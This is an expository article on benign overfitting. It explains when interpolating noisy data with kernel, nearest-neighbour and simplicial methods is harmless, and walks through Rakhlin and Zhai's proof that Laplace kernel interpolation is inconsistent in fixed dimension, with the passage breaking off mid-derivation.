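# Benign overfitting and dimension: when kernel and nearest-neighbour interpolation of noisy data is harmless

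## Fitting noisy data exactly: terms and question

Benign overfitting occurs when a predictor reproduces every label in its training data, including random errors, and still predicts new cases almost as well as any predictor could. Statisticians long regarded this as close to impossible. *Fit without fear*, a survey by Belkin (2021), quotes a standard textbook's warning that models with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly". Experiments in the 2010s contradicted this for neural networks and for kernel methods, an older family of predictors that is much easier to analyse. Theorists have since tried to work out when fitting noise exactly is harmless, and much of their argument depends on the dimension d, the number of input coordinates.

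### Noise, risk and consistency

A regression data set consists of n pairs (x_i, y_i), independent draws from one distribution. Each input x_i is a point with d coordinates, and each label has the form

y_i = f(x_i) + ε_i.

Here f is the regression function, the average label at a given input, and ε_i is noise with mean zero and variance σ². A learning method turns the data into a fitted function f̂. Its risk is its expected squared error on a fresh pair (x, y), and because the fresh noise has nothing to do with f̂, the risk splits in two:

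E(y − f̂(x))² = σ² + E(f̂(x) − f(x))².

The first term is the Bayes risk, the lowest expected error any predictor can reach. The second is the excess risk, the mean squared distance between the fit and the true regression function. A method is consistent if its excess risk tends to zero as n grows. *Mind the spikes* (Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2023) states this as convergence in probability, meaning that the probability of a random data set giving an excess risk above any fixed positive tolerance tends to zero.

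In classification, the labels are classes, say −1 and +1, the risk is the probability of misclassifying a new case, and noise means wrong labels. In Belkin's version, each label is replaced, with probability q, by the result of a fair coin toss. Half of the replacements match the original label, so a fraction q/2 of the labels is wrong. This corruption doesn't change the best classifier, but it raises the Bayes risk from zero to q/2 if the input fully determined the clean label. At q = 0.8, the Bayes risk is 40%, compared with 50% for guessing.

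A predictor interpolates when f̂(x_i) = y_i for every training point. Its training error is then zero, and at each training input it differs from f by exactly the noise ε_i. The excess risk depends on how f̂ behaves between the data points, because a new input drawn from a continuous distribution almost never coincides with a training input. Infinitely many functions pass through the same data. Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018) point out in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning* that the interpolating functions in a kernel's function space come arbitrarily close, in mean square, to any square-integrable function. Interpolants can therefore be close to f or far from it, so a theorem about interpolation has to specify a rule for choosing one.

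The terminology is not quite settled. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, use "overfitting" literally, for a fit closer to the data than the noise warrants, whether or not this makes predictions worse. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, prefer "benign interpolation" because many readers take "overfitting" to imply bad predictions.

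### Kernels and the ridgeless limit

A kernel k(x, x′) is a function that scores the similarity of two inputs. Two standard choices are

- the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/γ²), and
- the Laplace kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖/γ).

Both kernels equal 1 when the inputs coincide and fall towards 0 as they move apart. A smaller bandwidth γ makes the fall steeper and the kernel narrower. The Laplace kernel is 0.37 for two points one bandwidth apart and less than 0.01 for two points five bandwidths apart. Rakhlin and Zhai (2018), in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*, write this kernel with an inverse width c = 1/γ, so a large c means a small bandwidth.

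Every kernel defines a space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space or RKHS. The members are weighted sums of kernel bumps, g(x) = Σ c_i k(x, z_i), together with the limits of such sums. The squared norm of a sum is Σ_i Σ_j c_i c_j k(z_i, z_j). This norm grows when a function takes large values and also when it changes quickly. For the Laplace kernel in one dimension, the formula that Rakhlin and Zhai derive reduces, up to a constant factor, to

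‖g‖² = ∫ g(x)² dx + γ² ∫ g′(x)² dx.

The bandwidth is in effect the price of steepness. With a small γ, sharp turns cost little.

In higher dimensions the norm can also involve higher derivatives. A Sobolev space of order s contains the functions whose derivatives up to order s have finite mean square, and its squared norm is the sum of those mean squares. The monograph *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) shows that the RKHS of a Matérn kernel with smoothness parameter α is the Sobolev space of order s = α + d/2, with a norm that agrees up to constants. The Laplace kernel is the Matérn kernel with α = 1/2, so s is 1 in one dimension and 2 in three. The Gaussian kernel is the limit as α goes to infinity, and every function in its RKHS has derivatives of all orders. A bound on a Sobolev norm therefore bounds the derivatives, which limits how abruptly a function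 can jump to a noisy label and come back.

Kernel ridge regression picks the function g in the RKHS that minimises

(1/n) Σ (g(x_i) − y_i)² + λ‖g‖².

The penalty λ > 0 trades closeness of fit against smoothness. Although the RKHS may have infinitely many dimensions, the solution is a weighted sum of just n bumps, one centred on each training input. The reason is short: any part of g orthogonal to those bumps is zero at every training input, so it adds to the norm without improving the fit. Solving for the n weights gives

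f̂(x) = k(x, X)(K + nλI)^(-1) y,

where K is the n-by-n matrix of similarities among the training inputs, k(x, X) is the row of similarities between x and the training inputs, I is the identity matrix and y is the column of labels.

Now let λ go to zero. Dividing the objective by λ leaves ‖g‖² with a weight of 1 and multiplies the data error by a factor that grows without bound, so in the limit any misfit at all is too expensive. The minimiser becomes the function of smallest norm among those that fit the labels exactly:

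f̂(x) = k(x, X)K^(-1) y.

This function equals y_i at x = x_i because k(x_i, X) is the i-th row of K, and K K^(-1) y = y. It is the minimum-norm interpolant, and the method is also called kernel ridgeless regression. The inverse exists for the Gaussian and Laplace kernels whenever the training inputs are distinct. Haas and colleagues show that gradient flow, the continuous-time form of gradient descent, converges to the same function if it starts from zero and has no penalty, so the formula also describes plain training without early stopping.

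### The spacing between data points

An interpolant must be steeper when the noisy data points are closer together. If two neighbours at distance r have labels that differ by σ, any function through both must have a slope of at least σ/r somewhere between them.

Suppose the n inputs spread over a region of volume 1 with a density that is nowhere very high or very low. A ball of radius r around one of them contains on average about n·r^d of the others, up to a constant that depends on d, because its volume is proportional to r^d. That number passes 1 when r is of order n^(-1/d), which is the typical distance to the nearest neighbour. Rakhlin and Zhai prove a sharper version. For any share below 100%, such as nine tenths, at least that share of the points have their nearest neighbour (or the region's boundary, if closer) at a distance between two fixed multiples of n^(-1/d), with a probability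 that approaches 1 as n grows.

The quantity n^(-1/d) is also the side length of each cube when a d-dimensional unit cube is cut into n equal cubes, which makes it easy to tabulate.

| Dimension d | Spacing at n = 1,000 | Spacing at n = 1,000,000 | Growth in n needed to halve the spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 2 times |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 8 times |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1,024 times |
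| 100 | 0.93 | 0.87 | about 10^30 times |

A thousandfold increase in data brings neighbours a thousand times closer on a line, ten times closer in three dimensions, and about 7% closer in 100 dimensions. Actual Euclidean distances also include a factor of order √d, but it is the same in both columns and does not affect the comparison.

At any practical sample size, then, points are close together only in low dimension. But as n tends to infinity, the spacing goes to zero for every fixed d, even 100. It stays away from zero only if d grows with n, and growth in proportion to log n is enough, since n^(-1/d) = exp(−(log n)/d).

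### A smooth part plus spikes

An interpolant that predicts well must follow f over most of the input space and still pass through labels that lie off f. Bartlett and colleagues write such a function as f̂ = f̂₀ + Δ, where f̂₀ is a simple component useful for prediction and Δ is a spiky component that fits the noise. The idea of a simple function with added spikes is a little older than the theory of kernel interpolation. *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers* (Wyner, Olson and colleagues, 2015) describes both methods, which combine many decision trees, as producing a "spiked-smooth" classifier, in which a mislabelled point changes the fit only in its immediate neighbourhood.

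An extreme case shows that exact fitting need not increase the excess risk. Take any kernel k and add a term that equals σ² when the two inputs are identical and 0 otherwise. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* proves that the minimum-norm interpolant for this altered kernel is the ordinary ridge fit for k, with λ = σ²/n, plus a spike of zero width at each training input. Each spike's height is the gap between the ridge fit and the label. Although only the first function interpolates the data, it is identical to the ridge fit away from the training inputs, so the two have the same excess risk.

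Spikes of positive width do cost something, and a rough calculation gives the size. Let each spike have height about σ and width w. It occupies a volume of about w^d, so the n spikes together add roughly

n · w^d · σ² = σ² · (w / n^(-1/d))^d

to the excess risk. The base of the power is the width of a spike relative to the spacing. If that ratio stays fixed while n grows and d does not change, the damage remains a fixed multiple of σ² however much data arrives, because the spikes get narrower at exactly the rate at which they become more numerous. A ratio that tends to zero removes the damage in any dimension. A large d also helps even when the ratio is fixed: spikes half as wide as the spacing fill about half the space on a line and about a thousandth of it in ten dimensions. The sketch ignores overlaps and tails, and it treats w as something one may choose. For an actual kernel the norm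 determines the shape of the spikes, which is why the real theorems are hard.

### How the question arose

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, without the usual safeguards against overfitting. It fitted 100% of the training labels and classified 85.75% of the test images correctly. When they replaced the training labels with random ones, the same network again fitted 100% of them, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing gives. When only some of the labels were random, test error rose steadily with the proportion of random labels, so the networks were still learning from the remaining signal while memorising the random labels.

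This did not quite show that fitting noise is harmless, because photographs of cats and ships have very little label noise. In 2018, Belkin and colleagues addressed this by deliberately adding label noise and fitting it with kernel machines. In one synthetic problem with 50 coordinates, two well-separated classes and 1% label noise, the interpolating Gaussian-kernel classifier had a test error of 1%, which they identify as the optimal level. At 10% noise, it was slightly worse than optimal. When they moved the classes together until the best possible error was about 15.9%, the interpolant stayed within 5% of the optimum, even with further noise added. On that problem and on the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST, interpolating classifiers still did clearly better than chance with 80% of the labels corrupted.

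Classical learning theory could not explain this. Its guarantees bound the gap between training error and risk, and because an interpolant has zero training error, that gap is the whole risk. Belkin shows that for two classes, a useful bound would have to lie between q/2 and 1/2, or between 40% and 50% at q = 0.8, and no general bound is that tight. Bounds based on the RKHS norm are even worse. Belkin and colleagues proved that with noisy labels and a Gaussian kernel, any function that classifies all the training data correctly, and by a fixed margin on a fixed share of it, has a norm of at least A·exp(B·n^(1/d)) for positive constants A and B. The exponent contains the reciprocal of the spacing between points, so the norm grows very rapidly as the points get closer together, and most of the available bounds grow with it.

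Most of the successes came from high-dimensional data, and Rakhlin and Zhai saw none in their low-dimensional experiments. They asked whether high dimension was necessary, and proved that the Laplace kernel's minimum-norm interpolant is inconsistent in fixed dimension. Three views have developed around that result. The first is that high dimension is what makes interpolation harmless. The second is that harmlessness depends on the shape of the fit around each data point, so a suitably spiky function can interpolate safely even in one dimension. The third is that consistency is too strict a test for methods people actually use, and that it is more useful to ask how much harm interpolation does and whether that harm shrinks with the noise.

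These results concern noisy labels. Rakhlin and Zhai assume noise of plus or minus 1 on every label, and the lower bound of Haas and colleagues is a constant times σ², so it is zero when σ is zero. Neither result implies that interpolating clean data is harmful, and Wyner and colleagues observe that many image-recognition tasks have no noise in the statistical sense. The theorems also apply to large n with d held fixed, and their constants depend on d in ways the proofs don't specify. The n in a practitioner's data set may not be large enough for its d, since in 100 dimensions a million points are still nearly as far apart as a thousand.

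## Nearest-neighbour and triangulation rules in fixed dimension

The 1-nearest-neighbour rule (1-NN) is the simplest interpolating predictor. It needs no kernel and no training, and it gives a new input the label of the closest training input. Each training input is its own closest neighbour, so the rule reproduces every training label, including the wrong ones. According to Belkin, until the late 2010s 1-NN was the only common interpolating method with statistical guarantees for noisy data. Its limiting error can be derived in a few lines and doesn't involve the dimension d.

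### The limit of the 1-nearest-neighbour rule

For two classes, 0 and 1, let η(x) be the probability that an input x has label 1. The best classifier predicts the more likely class and errs at x with probability m(x) = min(η(x), 1 − η(x)). The Bayes risk R* is the average of m(x) over inputs.

In fixed dimension, the distance from x to its nearest neighbour is of order n^(-1/d), which tends to zero. If η is continuous, the neighbour's label and the label of x become two independent draws with the same probability η(x) of being 1. The rule errs when the draws differ, which happens with probability

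η(x)(1 − η(x)) + (1 − η(x))η(x) = 2η(x)(1 − η(x)).

The limiting error is therefore 2E[η(1 − η)]. One of the two factors is m and the other is at most 1, so the limit is at most 2E[m] = 2R*. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved this bound in 1967. Since η(1 − η) = m(1 − m), which is concave in m, the limit is also at most 2R*(1 − R*). *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (Belkin, Hsu and Mitra, 2018) cites this slightly sharper bound. The limit equals 2R*(1 − R*) when the noise level is the same everywhere.

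Continuity of η simplifies the argument but isn't necessary. In *Universal consistency of the k-NN rule in metric spaces and Nagata dimension*, Pestov (2025) treats each training label as generated from a uniform random number Z_i, with label 1 if Z_i ≤ η(x_i). The same Z_i would have produced a different label at x with probability |η(x_i) − η(x)|. For the nearest neighbour, this probability tends to zero on average even if η has jumps, so the factor of two holds for every distribution on ordinary d-dimensional space. The result depends on a combinatorial condition on how balls in the space can overlap. Infinite-dimensional Hilbert space violates this condition, as does the real line under a suitably altered distance. Pestov shows that in such spaces the error of 1-NN can stay above zero even when the labels contain no noise.

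*Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), an overview of the field, works through a case with 10% noise. The inputs are uniform on an interval and η(x) = 0.9 everywhere, as if every true label were 1 and a random 10% were flipped. 1-NN copies the label of the nearest training point, which disagrees with a new noisy label with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, so its error is 18%, against a Bayes risk of 10%. Measured against the true labels, 1-NN errs only when the copied label was flipped, which happens 10% of the time, while the best classifier makes no errors. These figures hold at every sample size because η is constant, so the distance to the neighbour doesn't matter.

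The same argument works for regression. If x′ is the nearest neighbour of x and ε′ is the noise in its label, then

f̂(x) − f(x) = (f(x′) − f(x)) + ε′.

For a continuous f, the bracket tends to zero but the noise term keeps its variance σ², so the excess risk tends to σ² and the total risk to 2σ², again twice the Bayes risk. A predictor with this much risk is often useless in regression. Predicting the mean of f everywhere has an excess risk equal to the variance of f across inputs, so copying the nearest label is worse than predicting this constant when σ² is larger than the variance of f.

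Dimension affects only how quickly the nearest neighbour approaches the query point as n grows. Under 1-NN, each training point determines the prediction for all inputs closer to it than to any other training point. These regions fill the space in every dimension, and by symmetry each has an average probability of 1/n. Their share of the space therefore does not shrink as dimension rises, unlike that of a bump half as wide as the spacing between data points. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, then on average a tenth of the space gets a wrong prediction, whether d is 1 or 1,000.

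### More neighbours, and how much noise gets through

The standard remedy is to take a majority vote over the k nearest neighbours, or an average in regression. Charles Stone proved in 1977 that the k-nearest-neighbour rule is consistent for every distribution if k tends to infinity and k/n tends to zero. The first condition makes the noise average out (in regression, its variance is σ²/k), and the second keeps all k neighbours close to the query. Before this proof, nobody knew whether any method was consistent for every distribution.

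The price is that the rule stops interpolating, since a training point's own label is now only one vote among k. For 10% flips and constant η, the errors follow from counting votes:

| k | Error on the training labels | Error against true labels | Error against fresh noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 10% | 18% |
| 3 | 9.0% | 2.8% | 12.2% |
| 5 | 9.8% | 0.9% | 10.7% |

With three neighbours, the other two already outvote a flipped training label 81% of the time. As the number of neighbours grows, training error rises towards the noise rate and test error falls towards it. This is the behaviour recommended in classical statistics, and in a plain vote the two changes occur together. With weighted votes, test error can fall without training error rising. Some rules that let a neighbour's weight grow without bound as the query approaches it interpolate the training data and are still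 consistent.

Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, measures the same transition in bits. The stored noise is the information the trained model contains about its training labels beyond what the inputs provide. All n labels can be recovered from an interpolating model and the training inputs, so this quantity is n·H(Y|X) for every interpolator, where H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about a label given its input. When 10% of labels are flipped, that is 0.47 bits per label. The expressed information at a new input x is the entropy of the prediction at x over random draws of the training sample. It is zero if every sample gives the same prediction.

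For 1-NN the expressed information tends to H(Y|X), so each prediction is as noisy as a fresh label. It is smaller for larger fixed k, and falls exponentially in k wherever η is bounded away from 1/2. In the 10% example it is 0.18 bits for k = 3 and 0.07 bits for k = 5. If k grows as Stone's theorem requires, it tends to zero. Nikolaou also derives a rate for this decline when k is of order n^(2/(d+2)), under smoothness and margin conditions. The decline is slower for larger d.

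A simulation with 4,096 training points measures the difference between storing label noise and expressing it in predictions. One feature carries the signal, 16 binary features are irrelevant, and the noise rate is 20% or 10% depending on the value of the informative feature. Any exact interpolator of these data stores about 2,437 bits of label noise. 1-NN expressed 0.642 bits per prediction and had an excess risk of 0.125, somewhat above its large-sample limits of 0.595 bits and 0.10. A random forest that fitted the training labels just as closely expressed 0.045 bits and had an excess risk of 0.005. For two classes, the expressed information is a rescaling of how often the prediction departs from its usual value, so the limits for 1-NN are Cover and Hart's in other units. The new result is that all exact interpolators of the same data store the same amount of label noise, so that amount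 cannot explain why some do well and others badly.

### Linear interpolation on a triangulation

Belkin and colleagues analysed simplicial interpolation, which still interpolates but uses more than one label per prediction. It divides the region spanned by the training inputs into simplices with data points as their corners. A simplex in d dimensions has d + 1 corners, so it is a segment in one dimension, a triangle in two and a tetrahedron in three. Inside each simplex, the fitted function is the unique linear function that matches the labels at the corners. In one dimension, the rule joins neighbouring data points with straight lines, and minimum-norm interpolation with the Laplace kernel approaches the same function as the bandwidth grows.

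A point x in a simplex with corners x_1, …, x_(d+1) has barycentric weights w_1, …, w_(d+1), the unique non-negative numbers that sum to 1 and satisfy x = Σ w_i x_i. The prediction is the average of the corner labels with these weights, f̂(x) = Σ w_i y_i. At a corner, one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, so the rule reproduces that label exactly. Elsewhere,

f̂(x) − f(x) = Σ w_i (f(x_i) − f(x)) + Σ w_i ε_i.

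The first sum goes to zero as n grows if f is smooth and the simplices shrink. They do shrink in the Delaunay triangulation, a standard construction that avoids long thin simplices where it can. The second sum is the noise, and its terms are independent with mean zero, so its expected square is σ² Σ w_i². The excess risk therefore depends on the average of Σ w_i² over the simplex.

That average is easy to find with a stick of length 1. If x is uniform in the simplex, its weights have the same joint distribution as the lengths of the d + 1 pieces that result from cutting the stick at d random places. The first piece is longer than t exactly when all d cuts fall beyond t, which has probability (1 − t)^d. Hence

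E[w_1²] = ∫ 2t(1 − t)^d dt = 2/((d + 1)(d + 2)),

with t running from 0 to 1. Every weight has the same distribution, so adding up d + 1 of them gives

E[Σ w_i²] = 2/(d + 2).

With constant noise variance σ², the excess risk of simplicial interpolation therefore tends to 2σ²/(d + 2). Belkin and colleagues prove this as an upper bound, with the average noise variance in place of σ², when the inputs are uniform on a convex polytope and the regression function is smooth. An equally weighted average of d + 1 labels would have variance σ²/(d + 1), so the unequal weights increase the variance by less than a factor of two.

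### Classification and the margin condition

For classification, the rule interpolates the labels 0 and 1 and predicts 1 where the result exceeds 1/2. If one corner has a wrong label and the others are right, the prediction is wrong only where that corner's weight exceeds 1/2. By the stick argument, this region is a fraction 1/2^d of the simplex. Under 1-NN, the same wrong label causes errors in about 1/d of the simplex. In ten dimensions, the affected fraction is about 0.1% with interpolation and roughly 10% with 1-NN.

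In high dimension, though, a simplex rarely has only one wrong corner. At 10% noise and d = 100, about ten of the 101 labels are wrong, and the prediction fails where their combined weight exceeds 1/2. If we place the t pieces that belong to wrong labels first on the stick, their total length exceeds 1/2 exactly when fewer than t of the d cuts fall in the first half. This is as likely as getting fewer than t heads in d fair coin tosses. The expected number of heads is d/2, and the expected number of wrong labels is about d/10. The gap grows in proportion to d, while random fluctuations grow only like √d, so the probability of failure falls exponentially with d. At this noise level it falls at least as fast as 0.8^d.

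The argument needs the gap, which is why the theorem has a margin condition: there must be a constant h > 0 with |η(x) − 1/2| ≥ h at every input. If η also varies smoothly within each class and the boundary between the classes has finite area, Belkin and colleagues show that the limiting risk is at most

R* · (1 + c₁ exp(−c₂ d)),

where the positive constants c₁ and c₂ depend on h but not on d. Without the margin condition, η can lie close to 1/2, where nearly half the labels are wrong and the coin-toss gap closes. The general bound on the excess is then √(8σ²/(d + 2)), with σ² again the average noise variance. It is of order 1/√d and quite loose. Applied to 10% flips, it drops below 1-NN's excess of 8 percentage points only from d = 111 onwards.

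The table compares the two rules in the limit of large n. In the classification columns, 10% of the labels are flipped and error is measured against the true labels.

| Dimension d | Regression excess, 1-NN | Regression excess, simplicial | Classification error, 1-NN | Classification error, simplicial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ² | 0.67σ² | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | σ² | 0.50σ² | 10% | 8.2% |
| 10 | σ² | 0.17σ² | 10% | 1.0% |
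| 100 | σ² | 0.02σ² | 10% | less than one in a billion |

The triangulation and nearest-neighbour rules have the same classification error at d = 1 because a straight line between labels 0 and 1 crosses 1/2 at the midpoint, where the nearest neighbour changes.

No data set will reach the limit described in the last row. Outside the region spanned by the training inputs, the rule of Belkin and colleagues predicts a constant 1/2. The probability that a new input falls there goes to zero, but its leading term is proportional to (log n)^(d−1)/n, which starts to fall only once log n exceeds d − 1. For d = 100, that takes about 10^43 data points. The simplices must also become small before the first sum in the error is negligible, and they shrink no faster than the spacing n^(-1/d). High dimension reduces the damage from noise here but makes f much harder to estimate.

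Simplicial interpolation is inconsistent for every fixed d because its error from label noise, 2σ²/(d + 2), doesn't depend on n. More data makes the simplices smaller, but each prediction still averages d + 1 labels, and that number grows only with d. 1-NN copies a single label in every dimension, so increasing d doesn't reduce its error from label noise.

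## The case for high dimension: the Laplace kernel theorem

Linear interpolation on a triangulation uses only d + 1 labels per prediction, whereas a kernel interpolant's prediction, k(x, X)K^(-1)y, is a weighted sum of all n labels. The bandwidth γ affects how far the weights spread, but Rakhlin and Zhai proved that for the Laplace kernel with d fixed, no choice of bandwidth averages the noise away as n grows.

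### The question and the choice of kernel

*Just Interpolate* (Liang and Rakhlin, 2018) had already given a guarantee for kernel interpolation when d is about as large as n. The guarantee relied on high dimension, the curvature of the kernel and favourable geometry in the data, and it applied to one particular scaling of the bandwidth. This left open whether high dimension was essential, or whether some other mechanism could make minimum-norm interpolation work in every dimension, perhaps with a bandwidth tuned to the data.

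Rakhlin and Zhai chose the Laplace kernel partly because it resembles ReLU networks, which are neural networks whose units output max(0, z) for an input z. The evidence for the resemblance came from *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, in which Belkin and colleagues counted the epochs (passes through the training data) that a kernel classifier needs to reach zero training error with the original labels and with random labels.

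| Data set | Laplace, original labels | Laplace, random labels | Gaussian, original labels | Gaussian, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 4 | 7 | 20 | 873 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8 | 21 | 46 | 1,066 |
| TIMIT (speech sounds) | 3 | 4 | 7 | 22 |

ReLU networks need about three times as many epochs to fit random labels as to fit the original ones. The Laplace kernel needs 1.3 to 2.6 times as many, and the Gaussian kernel up to 44 times. Belkin and colleagues conjectured that kinks matter here, since the Laplace kernel has a sharp peak where its two inputs coincide and a ReLU unit has a corner at zero. The Laplace kernel resembles ReLU networks in how fast it fits noise, but the two kernels did about equally well on test data, so the table is not evidence that the Laplace kernel predicts like a network. Bartlett and colleagues cite better evidence from several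 later papers, which closely relate the Laplace kernel's RKHS to that of the neural tangent kernel (NTK), the kernel that describes a very wide network trained by gradient descent from a standard initialization.

The Laplace kernel also has a practical advantage for a proof, which is that its norm has an explicit formula in terms of derivatives.

### The theorem

The assumptions are:

- The dimension d is odd and fixed.
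- The inputs are independent draws from a density on the unit ball, and the density lies between two positive constants.
- The regression function f is smooth and is not zero everywhere.
- The noise in each label is +1 or −1, with probability 1/2 each, independently of everything else.

Write f̂_γ for the minimum-norm interpolant with bandwidth γ. Then there is a constant C > 0 such that, with probability at least 1 − O(1/√n) over the training data,

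E(f̂_γ(x) − f(x))² ≥ C for every γ > 0.

The expectation is over a new input x. The constant C depends on d, on the density and on f, but not on n.

The theorem is strong because "for every γ" is inside the probability statement, so a single high-probability event covers all bandwidths. On that event, the excess risk is at least C however γ is chosen, whether by cross-validation or even with knowledge of f. A bound that held with high probability only for each fixed γ might fail for someone who tried thousands of bandwidths and kept the best.

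The theorem assumes binary noise for convenience, because it makes |f̂_γ − f| exactly 1 at every training input. Noise of ±σ reduces to this case if all labels are divided by σ, since the interpolant is linear in the labels. The constant then depends on f/σ, so the theorem does not determine how the damage changes with the noise level. The theorem does need f to be not zero everywhere. If it were, a very narrow kernel would give an interpolant that is almost zero except for thin spikes at the data points, and its excess risk would vanish.

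Rakhlin and Zhai restricted d to odd numbers for technical simplicity and expected the result to extend. *Kernel Interpolation in Sobolev Spaces Is Not Consistent in Low Dimensions* (Buchholz, 2022) later covered even dimensions from four upwards with a different proof.

### An upper limit on the norm

The Fourier transform of the Laplace kernel is proportional to (1 + γ²‖p‖²)^(-(d+1)/2), where p is the frequency. The RKHS norm weights each frequency by the reciprocal of this expression. When d is odd, (d+1)/2 is a whole number, so the power expands into finitely many terms and each term corresponds to derivatives of one order. In three dimensions, up to a constant factor,

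‖g‖² = ∫ g² + 2γ² ∫ |Dg|² + γ⁴ ∫ |D²g|²,

where Dg and D²g collect the first and second derivatives. In general the sum runs up to derivatives of order (d+1)/2, with the factor γ^(d+1) in front of the last term. This is a Sobolev norm of order (d+1)/2, only half a derivative above the d/2 at which a Sobolev norm begins to control the value of a function at a single point.

The proof bounds the norm of f̂_γ without computing f̂_γ, using only the fact that it has the smallest norm of all interpolating functions. The norm of any other interpolating function is therefore an upper bound. Rakhlin and Zhai construct a crude interpolating function by placing a smooth bump on each data point. The bump at x_i has height y_i, and its width is a small fraction of the distance from x_i to its nearest neighbour, so no two bumps overlap and their contributions add.

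Let δ = n^(-1/d) be the spacing. A bump of width about δ has i-th derivatives of order δ^(-i), spread over a volume of order δ^d, so it contributes about δ^(d−2i) to the integral of the squared i-th derivatives. Since nδ^d = 1, the n bumps together contribute about δ^(-2i). Multiplying by γ^(2i) and adding up gives

‖f̂_γ‖² ≤ (1/3) ∫ f² + O((γ/δ)² + … + (γ/δ)^(d+1)).

The first term on the right is the integral of the squared bumps, which can be made arbitrarily small by making the bumps small enough relative to the spacing. Rakhlin and Zhai choose the bumps so that it is at most a third of ∫ f². Everything else depends only on the ratio of bandwidth to spacing, and the rest of the proof treats large and small ratios separately.

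### Bandwidths of at least the order of the spacing

Suppose γ ≥ δ/A for some constant A. The last term of the norm is γ^(d+1) times the integral of the squared derivatives of order (d+1)/2, and it cannot exceed the whole norm, which is at most a constant times (γ/δ)^(d+1). The bandwidth cancels, leaving

∫ |D^((d+1)/2) f̂_γ|² ≤ constant · δ^(-(d+1)) = constant · n/δ.

So each data point's neighbourhood accounts, on average, for at most a constant times 1/δ of this integral, whatever the bandwidth. At most a tenth of the neighbourhoods can account for more than ten times the average, and the remaining points are enough for the argument.

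Morrey's inequality, a standard result on Sobolev spaces, converts this into a limit on how quickly the fit can change. In the form used here, a function's value at a point differs from its average over the surrounding ball of radius r by at most a constant times √r times the square root of the derivative integral. With a local integral of order 1/δ, the difference is at most a constant times √(r/δ). The same bound applies to f̂_γ − f, which is +1 or −1 at each data point, because the target f is smooth and subtracting it hardly affects the derivatives. If r = βδ for a small enough fraction β, the difference is at most 1/2, so f̂_γ − f has an average of at least 1/2 in absolute value over the ball around each data point, and therefore a mean square of at least 1/4 there.

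Each noisy label thus spoils the fit over a ball whose volume is proportional to (βδ)^d = β^d/n, so the total volume of n balls does not depend on n. For d = 3 and balls with a radius of a quarter of the spacing, the volume of one ball is (4/3)π(δ/4)³, or about 0.065/n. In a region of volume 1, this gives:

| Sample size n | Spacing | Radius of a ball | Volume of one ball | Volume of n balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
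| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 6.5 × 10^(-5) | 0.065 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 6.5 × 10^(-8) | 0.065 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.00025 | 6.5 × 10^(-11) | 0.065 |

Some of these balls overlap, but two can meet only if their centres are less than δ/2 apart. With uniformly random inputs, about 59% of the points have no other point that close, and the balls around those points fill about 3.9% of the region at every sample size. The mean squared error inside them is at least 1/4, so the excess risk is at least about 0.01, or 1% of the noise variance.

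The quarter is only an illustration, as the proof gives some fraction β without computing it. The true damage is also likely to be far greater than 1%, because the fit does not suddenly become correct at the edge of a ball.

### Narrower bandwidths

The bound on the derivatives loses its force when γ is much smaller than δ, because steepness then costs little and the spikes can be thin. The error now comes from the other part of the fit. If γ < δ/B for a large enough constant B, all the terms containing γ/δ add up to at most another third of ∫ f², so that

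‖f̂_γ‖² ≤ (2/3) ∫ f².

The norm contains ∫ f̂_γ² with a weight of 1, so this integral is also at most two thirds of ∫ f². By the triangle inequality, the squared error ∫ (f̂_γ − f)² is then at least (1 − √(2/3))², or about 3.4%, of ∫ f². As γ/δ falls further, the interpolant approaches zero everywhere except in ever thinner spikes, and in the limit it misses the whole signal.

The two ranges must meet, because a bandwidth in a gap between them might work. The argument for narrow kernels works only beyond a particular B, which depends on d, the density and f. The argument for wide kernels works for any A, but with a smaller constant when A is larger. Rakhlin and Zhai therefore find B first and then set A = B, so that every bandwidth falls under one argument or the other. The smaller of the two lower bounds serves as C. Each argument fails with probability O(1/√n), a rate that comes from applying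 Chebyshev's inequality to the average of the inverse distances between neighbours.

The rough calculation of spike volume suggested that a consistent interpolant needs spikes much narrower than the spacing between data points. It must also estimate f well in the gaps. In the Laplace kernel, a single parameter, γ, controls both the width of the spikes and the estimate in the gaps. Bartlett and colleagues describe the failure at small d as a lack of flexibility, because the interpolant cannot both estimate f and produce spikes that take up little volume.

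### The one-dimensional case, calculated exactly

On a line, the Laplace interpolant has a simple formula, so the conflict between the two demands on γ can be calculated. *MaxiMin Active Learning in Overparameterized Model Classes* (2019) gives the inverse of the kernel matrix K explicitly. If the inputs are in order, the only non-zero entries of K^(-1) lie on the diagonal and directly beside it. As a result, the fit between two neighbouring data points depends only on their two labels. Bartlett and colleagues compare the interpolant to a rope hanging from nails at heights y_i.

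Let x_1 < x_2 be neighbours with a gap of Δ. Minimising ∫ g² + γ² ∫ (g′)² between them leads to the equation g″ = g/γ², whose solution through both labels is f̂(x) = a·y_1 + b·y_2, with weights

a = sinh((x_2 − x)/γ) / sinh(Δ/γ) and b = sinh((x − x_1)/γ) / sinh(Δ/γ).

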